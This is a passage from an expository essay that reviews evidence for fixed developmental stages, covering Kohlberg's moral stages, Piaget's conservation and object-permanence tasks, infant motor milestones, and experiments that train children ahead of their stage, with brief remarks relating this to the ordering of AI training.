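Some of that backward movement may be a fault of measurement. Suppose that an interview places a person at the right stage 90% of the time, one stage too high 5% of the time and one stage too low 5% of the time. A boy who stays at stage 3 for four years will seem to regress if the first score is too high and the second is right, if the first is right and the second too low, or if the first is too high and the second too low. The chance of this is

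0.05 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0925.

So about 9% of people who had not changed would appear to have gone backwards. For a boy who had moved up a stage, the chance of appearing to go backwards is only 0.25%, because both errors would have to occur together.

Colby and colleagues checked this by interviewing some people twice within a few weeks, too soon for much real development. They found more downward changes between these interviews than between interviews several years apart, so error could account for all the regression in their study. But error also produces false progress. In the invented example, another 9% of the people who had not changed would appear to have moved up, and a defender of the theory can't discount only the errors that count against it. Error also doesn't explain the college students very well, because random mistakes should be scattered across all ages,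 whereas those students changed at about the same age and came to hold a recognisable philosophy.

### What became of stage 6

The new manual dropped stage 6, the highest stage, partly because few people reasoned at that level. Crain reports that Kohlberg had also come to think his dilemmas could not distinguish it from stage 5. He called it a "theoretical stage" and scored all postconventional answers as stage 5. In *Moral stages*, Kohlberg, Levine and Hewer (1983) discussed its "attenuation" and proposed a hypothetical seventh stage. Sonnert and Commons (1994), in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, later tried to preserve stage 6 by redefining it as a property of discussion between people, not of any individual alone.

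The long-term evidence for Kohlberg's order is mostly about stages 1 to 4, though the higher stages may still be worthwhile ideas in moral philosophy. In the Chicago study, stage 5 appeared only in the mid-twenties and never became common. Nobody can observe that stage 6 follows stage 5 if interviewers cannot identify anyone at stage 6.

### Moral stages in other societies

The cross-cultural evidence has a similar limit. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. He found the early and middle stages almost everywhere that researchers had interviewed people of suitable ages. He also found few violations of the order in the studies that followed individuals over time. Postconventional reasoning was rare in most places, and he found none in the samples from traditional villages and tribal communities. Crain writes that even stage 4 is rare among adults in isolated villages.

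Gibbs and colleagues revisited the question in 2007, reviewing 75 studies from 23 countries. These studies replaced dilemmas like Heinz's with a simpler questionnaire that asks people why it matters to do things like keep a promise or save a life. Again, older people generally gave more advanced reasons. But the questionnaire distinguishes only four stages, so the results can't show whether the postconventional stages are universal. Most of the studies were also cross-sectional.

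Reviewers who accept these findings disagree about how much of the theory the findings support. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, judged that the criteria for a strict stage model hold across cultures. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* accepts the common order but notes the objection that the highest level ranks individual principles above tradition and so conflicts with the values of collectivist cultures.

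Snarey gave examples of answers that the manual handled badly. Village leaders in Papua New Guinea thought that if nobody had helped Heinz, the community shared the blame for the theft. There is no obvious reason to rank this serious moral position below an argument about individual rights. If a manual has no category for such an answer, the scorer may put it at stage 3 because it mentions relationships, and then report that villagers rarely get beyond stage 3.

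Kohlberg and Mordecai Nisan had another explanation for the village results. Norms of care work well where everyone deals with everyone else face to face, so nothing pushes people beyond stage 3. When young people move to a city, they meet strangers and see the need for formal law. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the order of the stages may come from the order of people's experiences. Almost every child deals with parents before friends, and with friends before courts and governments. That could produce a common order of moral reasoning even if the mind could learn the lessons in another order. Interviews can't easily show whether the order comes from experience or from the mind, because almost everyone interviewed has had these experiences in the same order.

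### Gilligan's objection

The Chicago study included only boys. Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that Kohlberg had mistaken a typically male form of moral development for human development in general. In her view, women more often think about care and responsibility within relationships, and his scoring could misclassify this as the stage 3 wish to please.

Gilligan compared two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake said that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thought he should neither steal it nor let his wife die. She reasoned that he might go to jail and then be unable to look after her, so she wanted him to borrow the money or persuade the druggist. Amy scored lower, although she had looked for a way out of the dilemma, much like the Harvard student in Cox's example.

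Some early studies, including Holstein's, found that females scored lower, but later evidence does not support a general difference. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review found no significant difference between the sexes in most samples, and where men scored higher, they often had more education or better jobs. In *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults*, Kitchener, King and colleagues tested 61 young people in 1977 and 1979 with a questionnaire based on Kohlberg's theory. The females scored higher, and differences in verbal ability accounted for the gap. In 2000 Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined studies of the kinds of moral reasons people give. Women used care reasoning slightly more than men (by 0.28 of a standard deviation) and justice reasoning slightly less (by 0.19).

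Gilligan was therefore mostly wrong about scores, but she may have been right that the interview fails to measure something. If reasoning about care develops separately, in men as well as women, Kohlberg's sequence describes how ideas about justice develop and leaves out much of the rest of morality. Kohlberg eventually narrowed his claim in roughly this way.

### Piaget's stages outside Europe

In *Concrete Operational Development in Three Cultures*, Dasen (1975) compared how 190 Inuit, Aboriginal Australian and Ebrié children aged six to fourteen progressed through Piaget's stages. The Inuit, in Canada, and the Aboriginal Australians had traditionally hunted and gathered over large territories, which requires a good sense of space. The Ebrié, in Ivory Coast, were settled farmers who stored and exchanged food, so they had more reason to think about quantities. Dasen predicted that the Inuit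 and Aboriginal children would be quicker to grasp spatial ideas, such as the fact that water stays level in a tilted container, and that the Ebrié children would be ahead on conservation, the principle behind Piaget's pouring tasks.

The results largely supported this, though the conservation results were ambiguous between the ages of eight and eleven. Winstanley observes that an Inuit child may be at the concrete operational stage judged by the spatial tasks but not by conservation, while the reverse may be true of an Ebrié child. Piaget could reply that both abilities belong to the same stage, so their order was never part of the theory. The order of the stages would then stand, but a trainer has to schedule individual abilities and would still have little help in deciding which to teach next.

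In *The cross-cultural study of cognition and cognitive development*, Dasen concludes from his own and others' research that the substages of sensorimotor and concrete thought are "found everywhere and in the same succession", though children acquire particular concepts at different rates. He did not regard his work as a refutation of Piaget. Winstanley quotes an earlier summary in which Dasen says that children usually master conservation of matter first, then weight, then volume, but that this order describes group averages and does not hold for every child.

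The way researchers obtained much of this evidence also has a weakness. Dasen's method compares the share of children who pass a task at each age instead of following individual children over time. Winstanley explains that the theory itself justifies this substitution, because if development is sequential, a larger share of older children should pass. A pass rate that rises with age is therefore consistent with an invariant sequence, but it would also appear if children acquired the same abilities in different orders.

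Weisz and Zigler (1979) proposed another test of universality, comparing children with and without intellectual disabilities. If children who learn at such different speeds still went through Piaget's steps in the same order, this would lend his theory substantial support. The studies Weisz and Zigler reviewed mostly favoured a common order.

Many adults with little schooling, however, fail tests of formal operations, and so do a good number of educated ones. In a standard test, a person gets strings and weights and has to work out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. This requires changing one factor, such as the length of the string, while keeping the others, such as the weight, the same. Piaget conceded in 1972 that people might reach formal operations only in fields that suited their aptitudes and their work.

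People who fail a test of formal thought may still be capable of it. In the 1970s, Nicholas Blurton Jones and Melvin Konner found that San hunters in the Kalahari carefully separated what they had seen from what they inferred from tracks, and were willing to doubt one another's inferences. A hunter like this may reason from hypotheses every day and still fail the pendulum test. Formal thought may therefore be more widespread than the test results suggest. But if people use it in some tasks and not in others, it is hard to call it a general stage that they reach at about twelve.

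### Infants who never crawl

If any part of development follows a fixed order, we might expect it to be how infants learn to move, because muscles and balance limit what a baby can do. An observer can also tell whether a baby is crawling without a scoring manual.

The *WHO Motor Development Study* (2006) followed 816 children in Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. Trained fieldworkers visited them every month in the first year and every two months in the second. This table gives the ages by which 1% and 99% of the children had reached each of six milestones.

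| Milestone | Earliest 1% (months) | All but the latest 1% (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting without support | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| Standing with assistance | 4.8 | 11.4 |
| Crawling on hands and knees | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Walking with assistance | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| Standing alone | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Walking alone | 8.2 | 17.6 |

The ages overlap so much that a few healthy infants walk alone before others can sit up. The order is more regular, and about 90% of the children reached five of the milestones in the same sequence. But 4.3%, or about 35 children, never crawled on hands and knees. Healthed's *Babies almost all try crawling* mentions infants who scoot on their bottoms or roll instead. Someone who saw only the average ages could easily conclude that infants must crawl before they can walk.

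Culture also affects the timing. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a 2026 review, infants sat and walked earlier in a Jamaican community where carers massage and stretch them and place little importance on crawling. Infants in Tajikistan, many of whom spend long periods bound in a cradle, sat, crawled and walked later.

The true stage may be a level of control in the nervous system, which a child can reach without crawling. *Can Clinical Assessment of Postural Control Explain Locomotive Body Function* defends a view of this general kind. Brainerd's complaint applies here too, because we would need some way to detect the stage in a child who never crawled.

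A learner who can skip a step may still be better off taking it. *Association between infant crawling characteristics and fundamental movement skill development* found that children who had crawled too little tended to have weaker movement skills at preschool age. This does not show that crawling improves later skills, since children with poorer coordination might have crawled less to begin with.

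### Orders that hold by definition

Some of the regularity in these studies is little evidence about children. A baby who cannot stay upright without help cannot walk without help, so it was clear without a study in five countries that walking alone does not come before every form of standing. This order is one of Brainerd's measurement sequences.

The order of Kohlberg's stages may follow partly from his definitions, because he defined stage 4 to include the stage 3 understanding of good motives. If scorers credit someone with stage 4 only when that understanding is present, they will never find anyone at stage 4 without it, however children actually develop.

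Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, studied this logical order separately from the order in time. They asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students to sort moral statements by sophistication, and the students ranked them as Kohlberg would have. Students in both countries can evidently recognise his hierarchy, but their rankings don't show when they reached each stage, just as ranking sums by difficulty would not show when they had learned to do each one.

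A definition can rule out the reverse order, but two abilities could still develop at the same time. The definition of stage 4 doesn't require a person to spend years at stage 3 first. Many of the Chicago boys did, which is an empirical finding about those boys. A trainer who teaches the two kinds of reasoning separately is copying that delay.

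## Experiments that change the task a child is given

The first premise of the argument for staged training requires the abilities within each stage to rest on a single structure, which a fixed order of stages would not show. If they share a structure, a child who has one of these abilities should have the rest, and the materials the experimenter uses and who moves them should matter little. Psychologists have tested this by giving children of the same age slightly different versions of the same task.

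### Clay, weight and volume

Piaget himself found the first difficulty, which is that children pass different versions of the same task at different ages. An adult shows a child two equal balls of clay and rolls one into a sausage. At about six or seven, most children say that there is still as much clay as before. They usually don't agree that the sausage weighs the same until nine or ten, or that it takes up as much room in a glass of water until eleven or twelve.

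As Winstanley explains, one mental structure should be enough for all three tasks, so the theory doesn't explain why children master them at different times. An eight-year-old may say that the amount of clay is the same because you could roll the sausage back into a ball, and then deny that it weighs the same, although the same reasoning applies to weight. This lag, or décalage, lasts four or five years, about as long as the concrete operational stage itself.

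In 1968 Piaget attributed these delays to the "resistance of the objects", meaning that some things are harder than others to fit into a mental structure. Winstanley objects that this does not explain how objects resist. We know that weight resists more than matter only because children master it later, so the resistance can't explain the delay. Later writers suggested that weight and volume are more complex ideas and that a child's culture may make some materials easier to think about. These suggestions are more informative, but the more the content matters, the less the common structure explains.

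Piaget eventually argued that décalage contributes to development, because ideas that develop at different speeds come into conflict and resolving the conflict produces new structures. This may be right, but a theory that expects ideas to develop at different speeds can't also cite their developing together as evidence.

Carey, Zaitchik and Bascandziev (2016), in *Theories of Development*, point out that Piaget's book on children's ideas of quantity interpreted each set of results in two ways, as a change of general stage and as a change in the child's theory of matter. On the second explanation, a child who does not yet distinguish weight from density has a specific problem with weight, however well she reasons. Carey and colleagues think that this kind of explanation has held up, and that later research does not support the idea that general stages directly limit which concepts a child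 can master.

### Counters moved by accident

Children might also fail a task because they misunderstand what the adult wants. In the standard test of number, an adult sets out two equal rows of counters, asks whether they have the same number, spreads out one row and asks again. Children under six or seven tend to say the longer row has more. According to *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, Piaget's explanation was that they could still judge only by appearances.

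In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that the adult was misleading the children. An adult who deliberately rearranges the counters and then repeats the question seems to be hinting that the answer has changed. So McGarrigle and Donaldson had a "naughty teddy" escape from a box and disturb the row, as if by accident. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* notes that this leaves the structure of the task unchanged.

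McGarrigle and Donaldson tested 80 children aged four to six. The figures usually quoted are about 16% correct after the deliberate change and 62% after the accident. In a script for repeating the comparison from JoVE, which publishes filmed experiments, the adult says "Now, watch me" before the deliberate change but acts surprised when a naughty bear arrives to spoil the game. In 1979 Paul Light and colleagues had the adult move some pasta shells to another container because the first had a chipped rim. About 70% of five- and six-year-olds said the amount was the same, compared with 5% in the ordinary version.

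These differences are large, but the new versions may make the task too easy. A child who is watching the teddy instead of the counters might naturally answer "the same", which happens to be right. Chris Moore and Douglas Frye tested this in 1986 by having the teddy actually add or remove a counter. Children often still said nothing had changed, so some of those who passed the original teddy version had probably not understood conservation.

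In 1984, Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant tested conservation in 252 children aged five to eight. They asked some of the children only one question, after changing how the material looked. These children made fewer errors than those who were asked both before and after the change. But older children still did better than younger ones, and volume was still harder than number. The repeated question therefore explains some of the failures, but not the improvement with age or the difference in difficulty between volume and number (the décalage).

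### Hiding from policemen

Piaget thought that young children were egocentric, meaning they could not take another person's point of view. His main evidence came from a task using a model of three mountains. The child sits on one side, and the experimenter puts a doll somewhere else and asks the child to choose the picture that shows what the doll sees. Most children under eight fail, and those under six often choose their own view.

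In *Egocentrism in preschool children* (1975), Hughes replaced the mountains with a game. Two small walls formed a cross on the table, making four sections. Two toy policemen stood where together they could see into three of the sections, and the child had to hide a toy boy in the fourth. The 30 children were between three and a half and almost five, and each had four turns. They chose correctly on 108 of 120 turns, or 90%, where guessing would have given about 25%. Even the youngest group, with an average age of three years and nine months, scored 88%.

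Hughes then made the game harder for a new group of children, giving half of them three policemen and six sections. Four-year-olds were right 90% of the time and three-year-olds 70%. The children usually put the boy in the inside corner of a section, the part nearest the policemen, so they were not simply placing him as far away as possible.

Hughes thought this game and the mountains task tested separate abilities, although textbooks often present the game as a refutation of the task. A child hiding the boy must work out what a policeman can see, while a child choosing the right picture of the mountains must work out how the scene looks from the doll's position, including what is on the left and what is in front. Hughes accepted that children under eight generally lack the more complex forms of this second ability.

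In a simpler task, three- and four-year-olds could choose the picture showing another person's view of three dolls, provided they were first asked about that view and about the pictures. In 1975 Helen Borke let children answer by turning a copy of the scene instead of choosing a picture. Three-year-olds were right about 80% of the time when the scene contained familiar things such as animals and a lake, but only 42% of the time when it showed mountains. So children don't stop being egocentric at a single age, since a three-year-old may take another person's viewpoint in one task but not in another.

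### Looking at hidden objects

Piaget's baby who seemed to forget the watch under the napkin could have failed for a similar reason. To find a hidden toy, an infant has to remove the cover and then reach for what is underneath, and infants under about nine months have trouble combining two actions. So in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman measured how long infants looked instead of asking them to search.

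*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) used the same method with younger babies. Each baby watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, usually until the baby's interest fell by half. The experimenter then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 112 degrees. In the impossible event, an assistant secretly lowered the box and the screen swung through the full 180 degrees. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, as if they knew the box was still there.

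The babies might have looked longer at the impossible event just because they preferred the screen's longer swing. To test this, Baillargeon showed 12 of the 24 babies in the first experiment the same two screen movements without a box, and they looked at both for about as long. In a later experiment, those three-and-a-half-month-olds who had quickly lost interest in the screen also looked longer at the impossible event. If Baillargeon is right, infants understand that hidden objects still exist at least five months before Piaget thought they did.

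But looking time doesn't reveal why a baby is looking. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, pointed out that infants sometimes prefer what is new and sometimes, if they have not finished taking it in, what is familiar. The impossible event repeats the 180-degree swing that the babies have been watching. Let *L* be the general level of looking, *R* the effect of a change in the screen's rotation, *B* the effect of a change in whether there is a box, and *P* the effect of seeing something impossible. In their model, a change adds its effect and the absence of a change subtracts it. Looking times are then

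impossible event: *L* − *R* + *B* + *P*

possible event: *L* + *R* + *B* − *P*

and the difference between them is 2*P* − 2*R*. The difference is positive if babies notice the impossibility (*P* is above zero), but also if they notice nothing of the kind and prefer the familiar swing (*R* is below zero).

To separate the effect of impossibility from the effects of novelty and familiarity, Bogartz and colleagues habituated 36 infants to one of three events, one of which was impossible, and then tested every infant on four events. Novelty and familiarity explained how long the infants looked, but impossibility did not. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen the screen fewer times beforehand were more likely to prefer the familiar swing, as this account predicts.

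However, the model does not easily explain the results from Baillargeon's control group. Nothing is impossible without a box, so the difference should be −2*R*, but those babies showed no preference. Adding a box could give babies more to take in and so prolong their interest in the familiar swing, but the simple model does not include that effect. Both experiments also had only 12 infants in each group, too few to settle the matter.

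Difficulty in combining actions cannot fully explain why babies fail to search. In 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds to pull a towel or press a button to get a toy. The babies did this more often when they could see the toy through a clear screen than when an opaque one hid it, though the action was the same. Perhaps young infants have a faint memory of the hidden object, strong enough to affect looking but not reaching. If so, there is no yes-or-no answer to whether they have object permanence.

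Large replications give reason for caution about infant experiments in general. In 2020 the ManyBabies project tested 2,329 infants in 67 laboratories and confirmed that they prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies, but the effect was only about half as large as in earlier studies. In a more famous experiment, published in 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that 26 of 28 infants reached for a puppet that had helped another up a hill rather than one that had hindered it. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 500 infants, about 49% chose the helper. That test used reaching, not looking, and it doesn't bear directly on hidden objects. But advocates of early moral understanding should no longer rely on the 2007 result, and the drawbridge result needs a replication on the same scale.

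### Reaching for the wrong place

When babies begin to search for hidden objects, they make a mistake called the A-not-B error. An adult hides a toy several times at place A, and the baby finds it. The adult then hides it at place B while the baby watches, and after a short wait the baby reaches for A again. Piaget thought that infants of about eight to twelve months did this because they did not yet think of the toy as existing independently of their own actions.

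The error depends heavily on how long the infant has to wait before reaching. Adele Diamond followed 25 infants through the second half of their first year and found that they rarely made the error if they could reach at once. A delay of about two seconds was enough to produce it at seven and a half months, but by twelve months it took about ten seconds. Carey and colleagues describe how Diamond and the neuroscientist Patricia Goldman-Rakic traced the improvement to the maturing prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and the ability to suppress habitual responses. On their account, the infant's idea of an object does not change.

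In papers published in 1999 and 2001, Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues produced the A-not-B error without hiding anything, by waving one of two visible lids and letting the baby reach for it. They also found that babies who sat for the reaches to A and were then held upright for the reach to B tended to reach correctly, as twelve-month-olds would.

They explain both results by competition between two memories. Each reach to A leaves a trace that makes another reach to A more likely. The cue at B makes a reach to B more likely, but the memory of it fades during the delay, and when it has faded enough the baby reaches to A out of habit. Standing up weakens the habit because the baby formed it in a different posture. An older infant remembers the cue for longer, so the error appears only after a longer delay.

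If the baby made the error because she lacked the concept of an object, standing her up should not correct it. If standing only helps her use a concept she already has, as a defender of Piaget could argue, then the usual error is not evidence that she lacks the concept.

### Old and new ideas side by side

In the experiments so far, changing the task changes what children do, but Robert Siegler found that a child's approach can vary even when the task stays the same. In his studies of addition in the 1980s, the same child might work out 3 + 5 by counting from one, counting on from five, remembering the answer or guessing. Most children used at least three methods, and they sometimes solved the same sum differently on different days.

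In *Emerging Minds* (1996), Siegler compared development to overlapping waves. Children have several strategies at any time. With experience, the better ones become more common and the others gradually die away, while new ones appear. If a five-year-old counts from one in 60% of sums and remembers the answer in 20%, and a year later the figures have reversed, her typical method has changed without her moving up a stage on any particular day. The rising and falling curves for moral stages in Kohlberg's Chicago study look rather like these waves.

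Some early ideas still influence people after they have learned the science. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements as true or false, as quickly as possible. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, evolution and germs. Science and childhood intuition agreed on some statements, such as that the moon goes round the earth, and conflicted on others, such as that the earth goes round the sun. Students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted, even in subjects they had learned many years earlier.

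Researchers have concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses early intuitions but does not replace them. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* investigates whether the same is true of Piaget's counters, by testing whether adults who see one row spread out must still suppress the rule that a longer row has more counters.

Shtulman and Valcarcel's result might only mean that the conflicting statements were harder, since people take longer over harder questions. They reduced this problem by using statements with similar wording, and difficulty seems unlikely to explain a difference found in so many subjects. If they are right, passing a test shows that a person usually relies on the new idea, but they may still fall back on the old one when hurried or distracted. Piaget's condition of integration does not cover this, because the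 adult still has the early mistake alongside the new idea and has not worked it into a broader way of thinking.

### Moral stages and the choice of dilemma

Children's moral judgements also depend on how the story is told. Piaget reported that young children judge naughtiness by the damage done, so they think breaking fifteen cups by accident is worse than breaking one while stealing jam. Later experimenters told similar stories but made the characters' intentions more prominent and mentioned them closer to the question. Even the youngest children, aged four and five, then judged mainly by intention.

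Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton made a broader case against Kohlberg in a 2005 review. People tend to show their highest stage when they discuss stories like Heinz's. In experiments by Krebs and colleagues, the same people gave lower-stage answers about a business deal or about driving after drinking, and often about moral conflicts from their own lives. Krebs and Denton also interviewed people in bars and at parties, and these people scored lower there than they did later at a university.

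The bar results are the least persuasive, since alcohol impairs most kinds of thinking. The differences between dilemmas are harder to dismiss. Krebs and Denton concluded that people keep their old forms of moral reasoning when they acquire new ones, and choose among them according to the situation and what they want from it. For example, someone who reasons at stage 4 about the Heinz dilemma may reason at stage 2 when selling a car.

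The consistency Kohlberg reported may be partly due to how similar his dilemmas are. They all concern imaginary people, and the person answering has nothing to lose. Someone could respond consistently to these dilemmas and be much less consistent elsewhere, where consistency would matter more to anyone relying on the score.

### What defenders of stages give up

One common defence distinguishes competence, what a child can do, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion. Winstanley gives the example of tourists who have been taking photographs all day but do not think to photograph a pickpocket at work. Nobody would conclude that they can't use a camera. Likewise, a child who fails the mountains task might have the ability it tests but not have used it.

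John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill turned the distinction into a formula, and Winstanley discusses a later extension of it. In the original, the chance that a child passes a task is

*P* = *P*ₐ × *P*_b^(1 − *k*),

where *P*ₐ is the chance that she has the competence, *P*_b is the chance that the task brings it into use, and *k* rises from 0 to 1 as she grows older and the details of the task matter less. Suppose that *P*ₐ is 0.9 and *P*_b is 0.4. When *k* is 0.2, she has a 43% chance of passing. When *k* reaches 0.8, her chance is 75%, although her competence has not changed. A friendlier task with *P*_b at 0.9 would have given her an 83% chance at the younger age.

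This can explain the teddy and policemen results, but the experimenter observes only the pass rate and has to infer the rest. Almost any pattern of results can be reconciled with a single underlying competence if one is free enough in choosing *P*_b and *k*. Defending the structured whole this way therefore means giving up most of its predictions. It also means giving up Piaget's ages, because if the easier tasks reveal true competence, many abilities appear years before the stage to which he assigned them.

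Winstanley defends stages differently, by letting a child belong to a stage to some degree. The degree is the lowest share of children of a given age who pass any one of the stage's tasks. If 80% of eight-year-olds conserve matter, 50% weight and 20% volume, an eight-year-old belongs to the concrete operational stage to degree 0.2. This gives up sharp boundaries, which he thinks is realistic, and allows for differences such as those Dasen found between cultures. But the hardest task then decides the result, although Winstanley wanted to avoid giving too much weight to a single failure. And because the shares come from the age group, two eight-year-olds get the same degree even if one passes every task and the other passes none.

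The neo-Piagetians, who rebuilt Piaget's theory from the 1970s onwards, made larger concessions and gained more from them. Robbie Case kept four main stages and proposed that children progress through them partly because they become able to hold more in mind at once. He also proposed separate central structures for areas such as number, space and social life. A child who understands a number line can quickly learn to use it for arithmetic and street addresses, but it won't help her understand a story. Kurt Fischer thought that children normally develop unevenly. In his theory, a child reaches her upper limit only with familiar material and good support, and her ordinary performance may be well below that limit in one area and close to it in another.

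Case and Fischer thus drop the claim that abilities appear together across the whole mind, and claim only that they do so within an area. There is some evidence for this narrower claim. Carey and colleagues report that how well children understand what the body's organs do predicts how well they understand death. They also describe adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that impairs general intelligence but largely spares language. These adults knew as many facts about animals as typical twelve-year-olds, yet none understood life and death as well as most six-year-olds do. Some changes in thinking evidently involve more than learning facts, even if they don't spread to the rest of the mind.

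Executive function, a general ability that includes working memory and suppressing a tempting response, also improves greatly during childhood. In 79 children aged five to seven, it predicted their understanding of living things even after the researchers allowed for vocabulary. Carey and colleagues also cite a review of 100 studies, with almost 10,000 children aged three to six, which compared executive function with the ability to recognise that someone else holds a false belief. The two shared about 15% of their variation, and 8% after allowing for age and verbal ability. The connection is real, but one ability would be a poor guide to the other in any particular child.

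## Attempts to teach children ahead of their stage

If nobody can skip a stage, lessons from a later stage should fail, or at best leave a child with a few right answers that she can't apply to other problems. Since about 1960, psychologists have tested this by giving such lessons to some children and not to others. These experiments are the closest human counterpart to choosing an order for AI training, because a teacher decides what the learner hears and when.

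Piaget had little enthusiasm for speeding up children's development and called the question of how to do it "the American question". In his theory, a child learns by fitting new information into a mental structure she already has, and the structure changes a little in the process. *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts* (Gelman and Baillargeon, 1983) explains that a child with no relevant structure can therefore learn nothing from a lesson, while one who has part of the structure may benefit.

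### Training children to conserve

In 1969 Rochel Gelman published an experiment with five-year-olds who had failed tests of conservation for number, length, liquid and clay. She thought they might be paying attention to the wrong features of the display. The trained group worked through 32 problems of six trials each. On each trial, a child saw three rows of counters or three sticks, picked two that were the same (or two that were different) in number or length, and learned whether the answer was right.

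The first trial of each problem was easy, because a child who judged number by the length of the row would be right. In the next four trials, Gelman rearranged the display while the child watched, so that judging by appearance gave the wrong answer. The last trial had no misleading cues.

The children learned quickly. After training, they were almost perfect on number and length and could justify their answers. They were also right about 60% of the time on liquid and clay, which the training had not included, and the gains lasted for the two or three weeks that Gelman followed them. Their improvement on liquid and clay suggests that they had learned more than a trick for rows of counters. Age may matter, however, because in a partial replication, four-year-olds learned from feedback to respond to length but still failed a conservation test.

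Some briefer methods also worked. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a 1975 study by Botvin and Murray in which some first-graders who could not conserve discussed the tasks with children who could, while others only watched an experimenter test a group of children. Both sets of first-graders improved greatly, even on number and length, which the sessions had not covered. They had not simply memorised what they heard, because they usually explained that nobody had added or removed anything, whereas the children they had learned from more often said that the change could be reversed.

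In 1978 Gold gave 29 children, aged about five and a half, eight exercises in which they counted two rows and said whether the numbers matched. Afterwards, 22 passed one standard test of number conservation and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 19 also passed a conservation test with liquid, and the scores were slightly better after 14 weeks. None of the 19 children in the control group, who saw the same rows without counting them, passed any test at any time.

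The eight counting exercises more likely helped the children understand what the adult was asking than built a new mental structure. Gold's result is therefore good evidence that the standard test detects conservation later than children acquire it, and weaker evidence that teaching can help them acquire it sooner.

Reviewers in the early 1960s commonly said that training had no effect on conservation. By the late 1970s most said the opposite, including Brainerd, who also concluded that a child's stage did not determine how much she learned. Children who had shown no sign of conservation could learn it, and correcting their mistakes or telling them the rule worked about as well as letting them discover it. Researchers in Geneva had reported that children who already conserved a little gained most from training, but Brainerd objected that these children had also started ahead. If one child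 goes from two right answers to seven, and another from none to five, the first finishes higher but both have gained five.

### The reply from Geneva

Piaget proposed asking of any successful training whether the learning lasts, whether it carries over to other problems, and what the child could do beforehand. His colleagues suspected that many trained children had learned the right answer without acquiring the mental structure that makes it seem obvious.

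In 1961 the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund found some support for this. He used scales to teach children that a ball of clay weighs the same after a change of shape, then secretly removed a piece so that the scales contradicted the rule. All the trained children gave up the rule, while about half of those who had learned it without training kept it and looked for another explanation. The test is clever, but a child can reasonably change her mind because of a reading on the scales. Roll later used the same kind of challenge after a different training method and still found considerable transfer.

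Other studies give fairly good answers to Piaget's first two questions. In *Role of measurement operations in the acquisition of conservation*, Bearison taught 17 kindergartners to think of a quantity of liquid as a number of equal units. They went on to conserve area, mass, number and length, gave explanations like those of 17 children who had learned to conserve without training, and kept the gains for seven months. *The Training of Conservation of Number in Young Children* reports three experiments with 130 kindergartners, in which slightly older children gave some of the lessons. The effects lasted three months.

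The third question is harder, because the two sides interpret successful training differently. A Genevan can say the training worked because the child was nearly ready. Gelman and Baillargeon accept that the child must already have had some of the ability, but take this as evidence that preschoolers are more capable than Piaget thought. If Genevans judge readiness only by whether the training works, no experiment can count against their explanation.

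To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure readiness before training anyone. They could select children who fail even the easiest versions of the conservation task, such as the one with the naughty teddy, and train a random half of them. Some months later, an examiner who did not know which children had been trained would test all of them on unfamiliar materials, ask for their reasons and try to talk them out of their answers. The examiner would also give them other tasks from the concrete operational stage, such as asking whether a bunch of six roses and four tulips has more roses or more flowers.

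If the trained children did as well on all these tasks as children who had learned to conserve without help, it would be hard to argue that they lacked the real structure. If they passed only the tasks they had practised, the Genevans would be right. If they conserved everything but failed the flower task, that would count against a structure covering the whole stage but fit the narrower structures that Case proposed.

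Gelman and Baillargeon, who reviewed the existing studies, thought it premature to conclude that younger and older children think in the same way, because preschoolers often need carefully designed help to succeed and then transfer what they have learned to only a limited range of tasks. Even so, the strict claim that children cannot learn to conserve before about seven is false.

### Arguments from a higher moral stage

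Kohlberg's stages allow a better test of invariant sequence, because a teacher can present an argument from any stage and see which way the child moves. Elliot Turiel, one of Kohlberg's colleagues, did this in 1966 with seventh-grade boys. Some heard arguments one stage below their own, some one stage above and some two stages above. The arguments took both sides of each dilemma, so a boy could not just copy a verdict. Turiel interviewed the boys again a week later and concluded that arguments one stage above had the most influence.

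Writers on moral education therefore advised teachers to argue one stage above their pupils. Berkowitz, in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, showed that the evidence for this advice was weak. The boys who heard arguments from one stage above had hardly developed, and did well only by comparison with the control group, which had gone backwards. Subtracting a control group's change is normal, but there is no obvious reason why boys who heard no arguments should regress in a week, so the difference may have been due to chance. In a similar experiment by Keasey in 1973, children who heard arguments one stage up had gained more than the others after a day, but not after two weeks.

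To investigate why the next stage might be special, Rest asked adolescents to put arguments from each stage into their own words. About half understood the stage above their own, and most of these already used some higher-stage reasoning. Of the adolescents who did, 84% understood arguments above their main stage, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. This resembles the Genevan finding on conservation, since people learned most easily what they had partly learned already.

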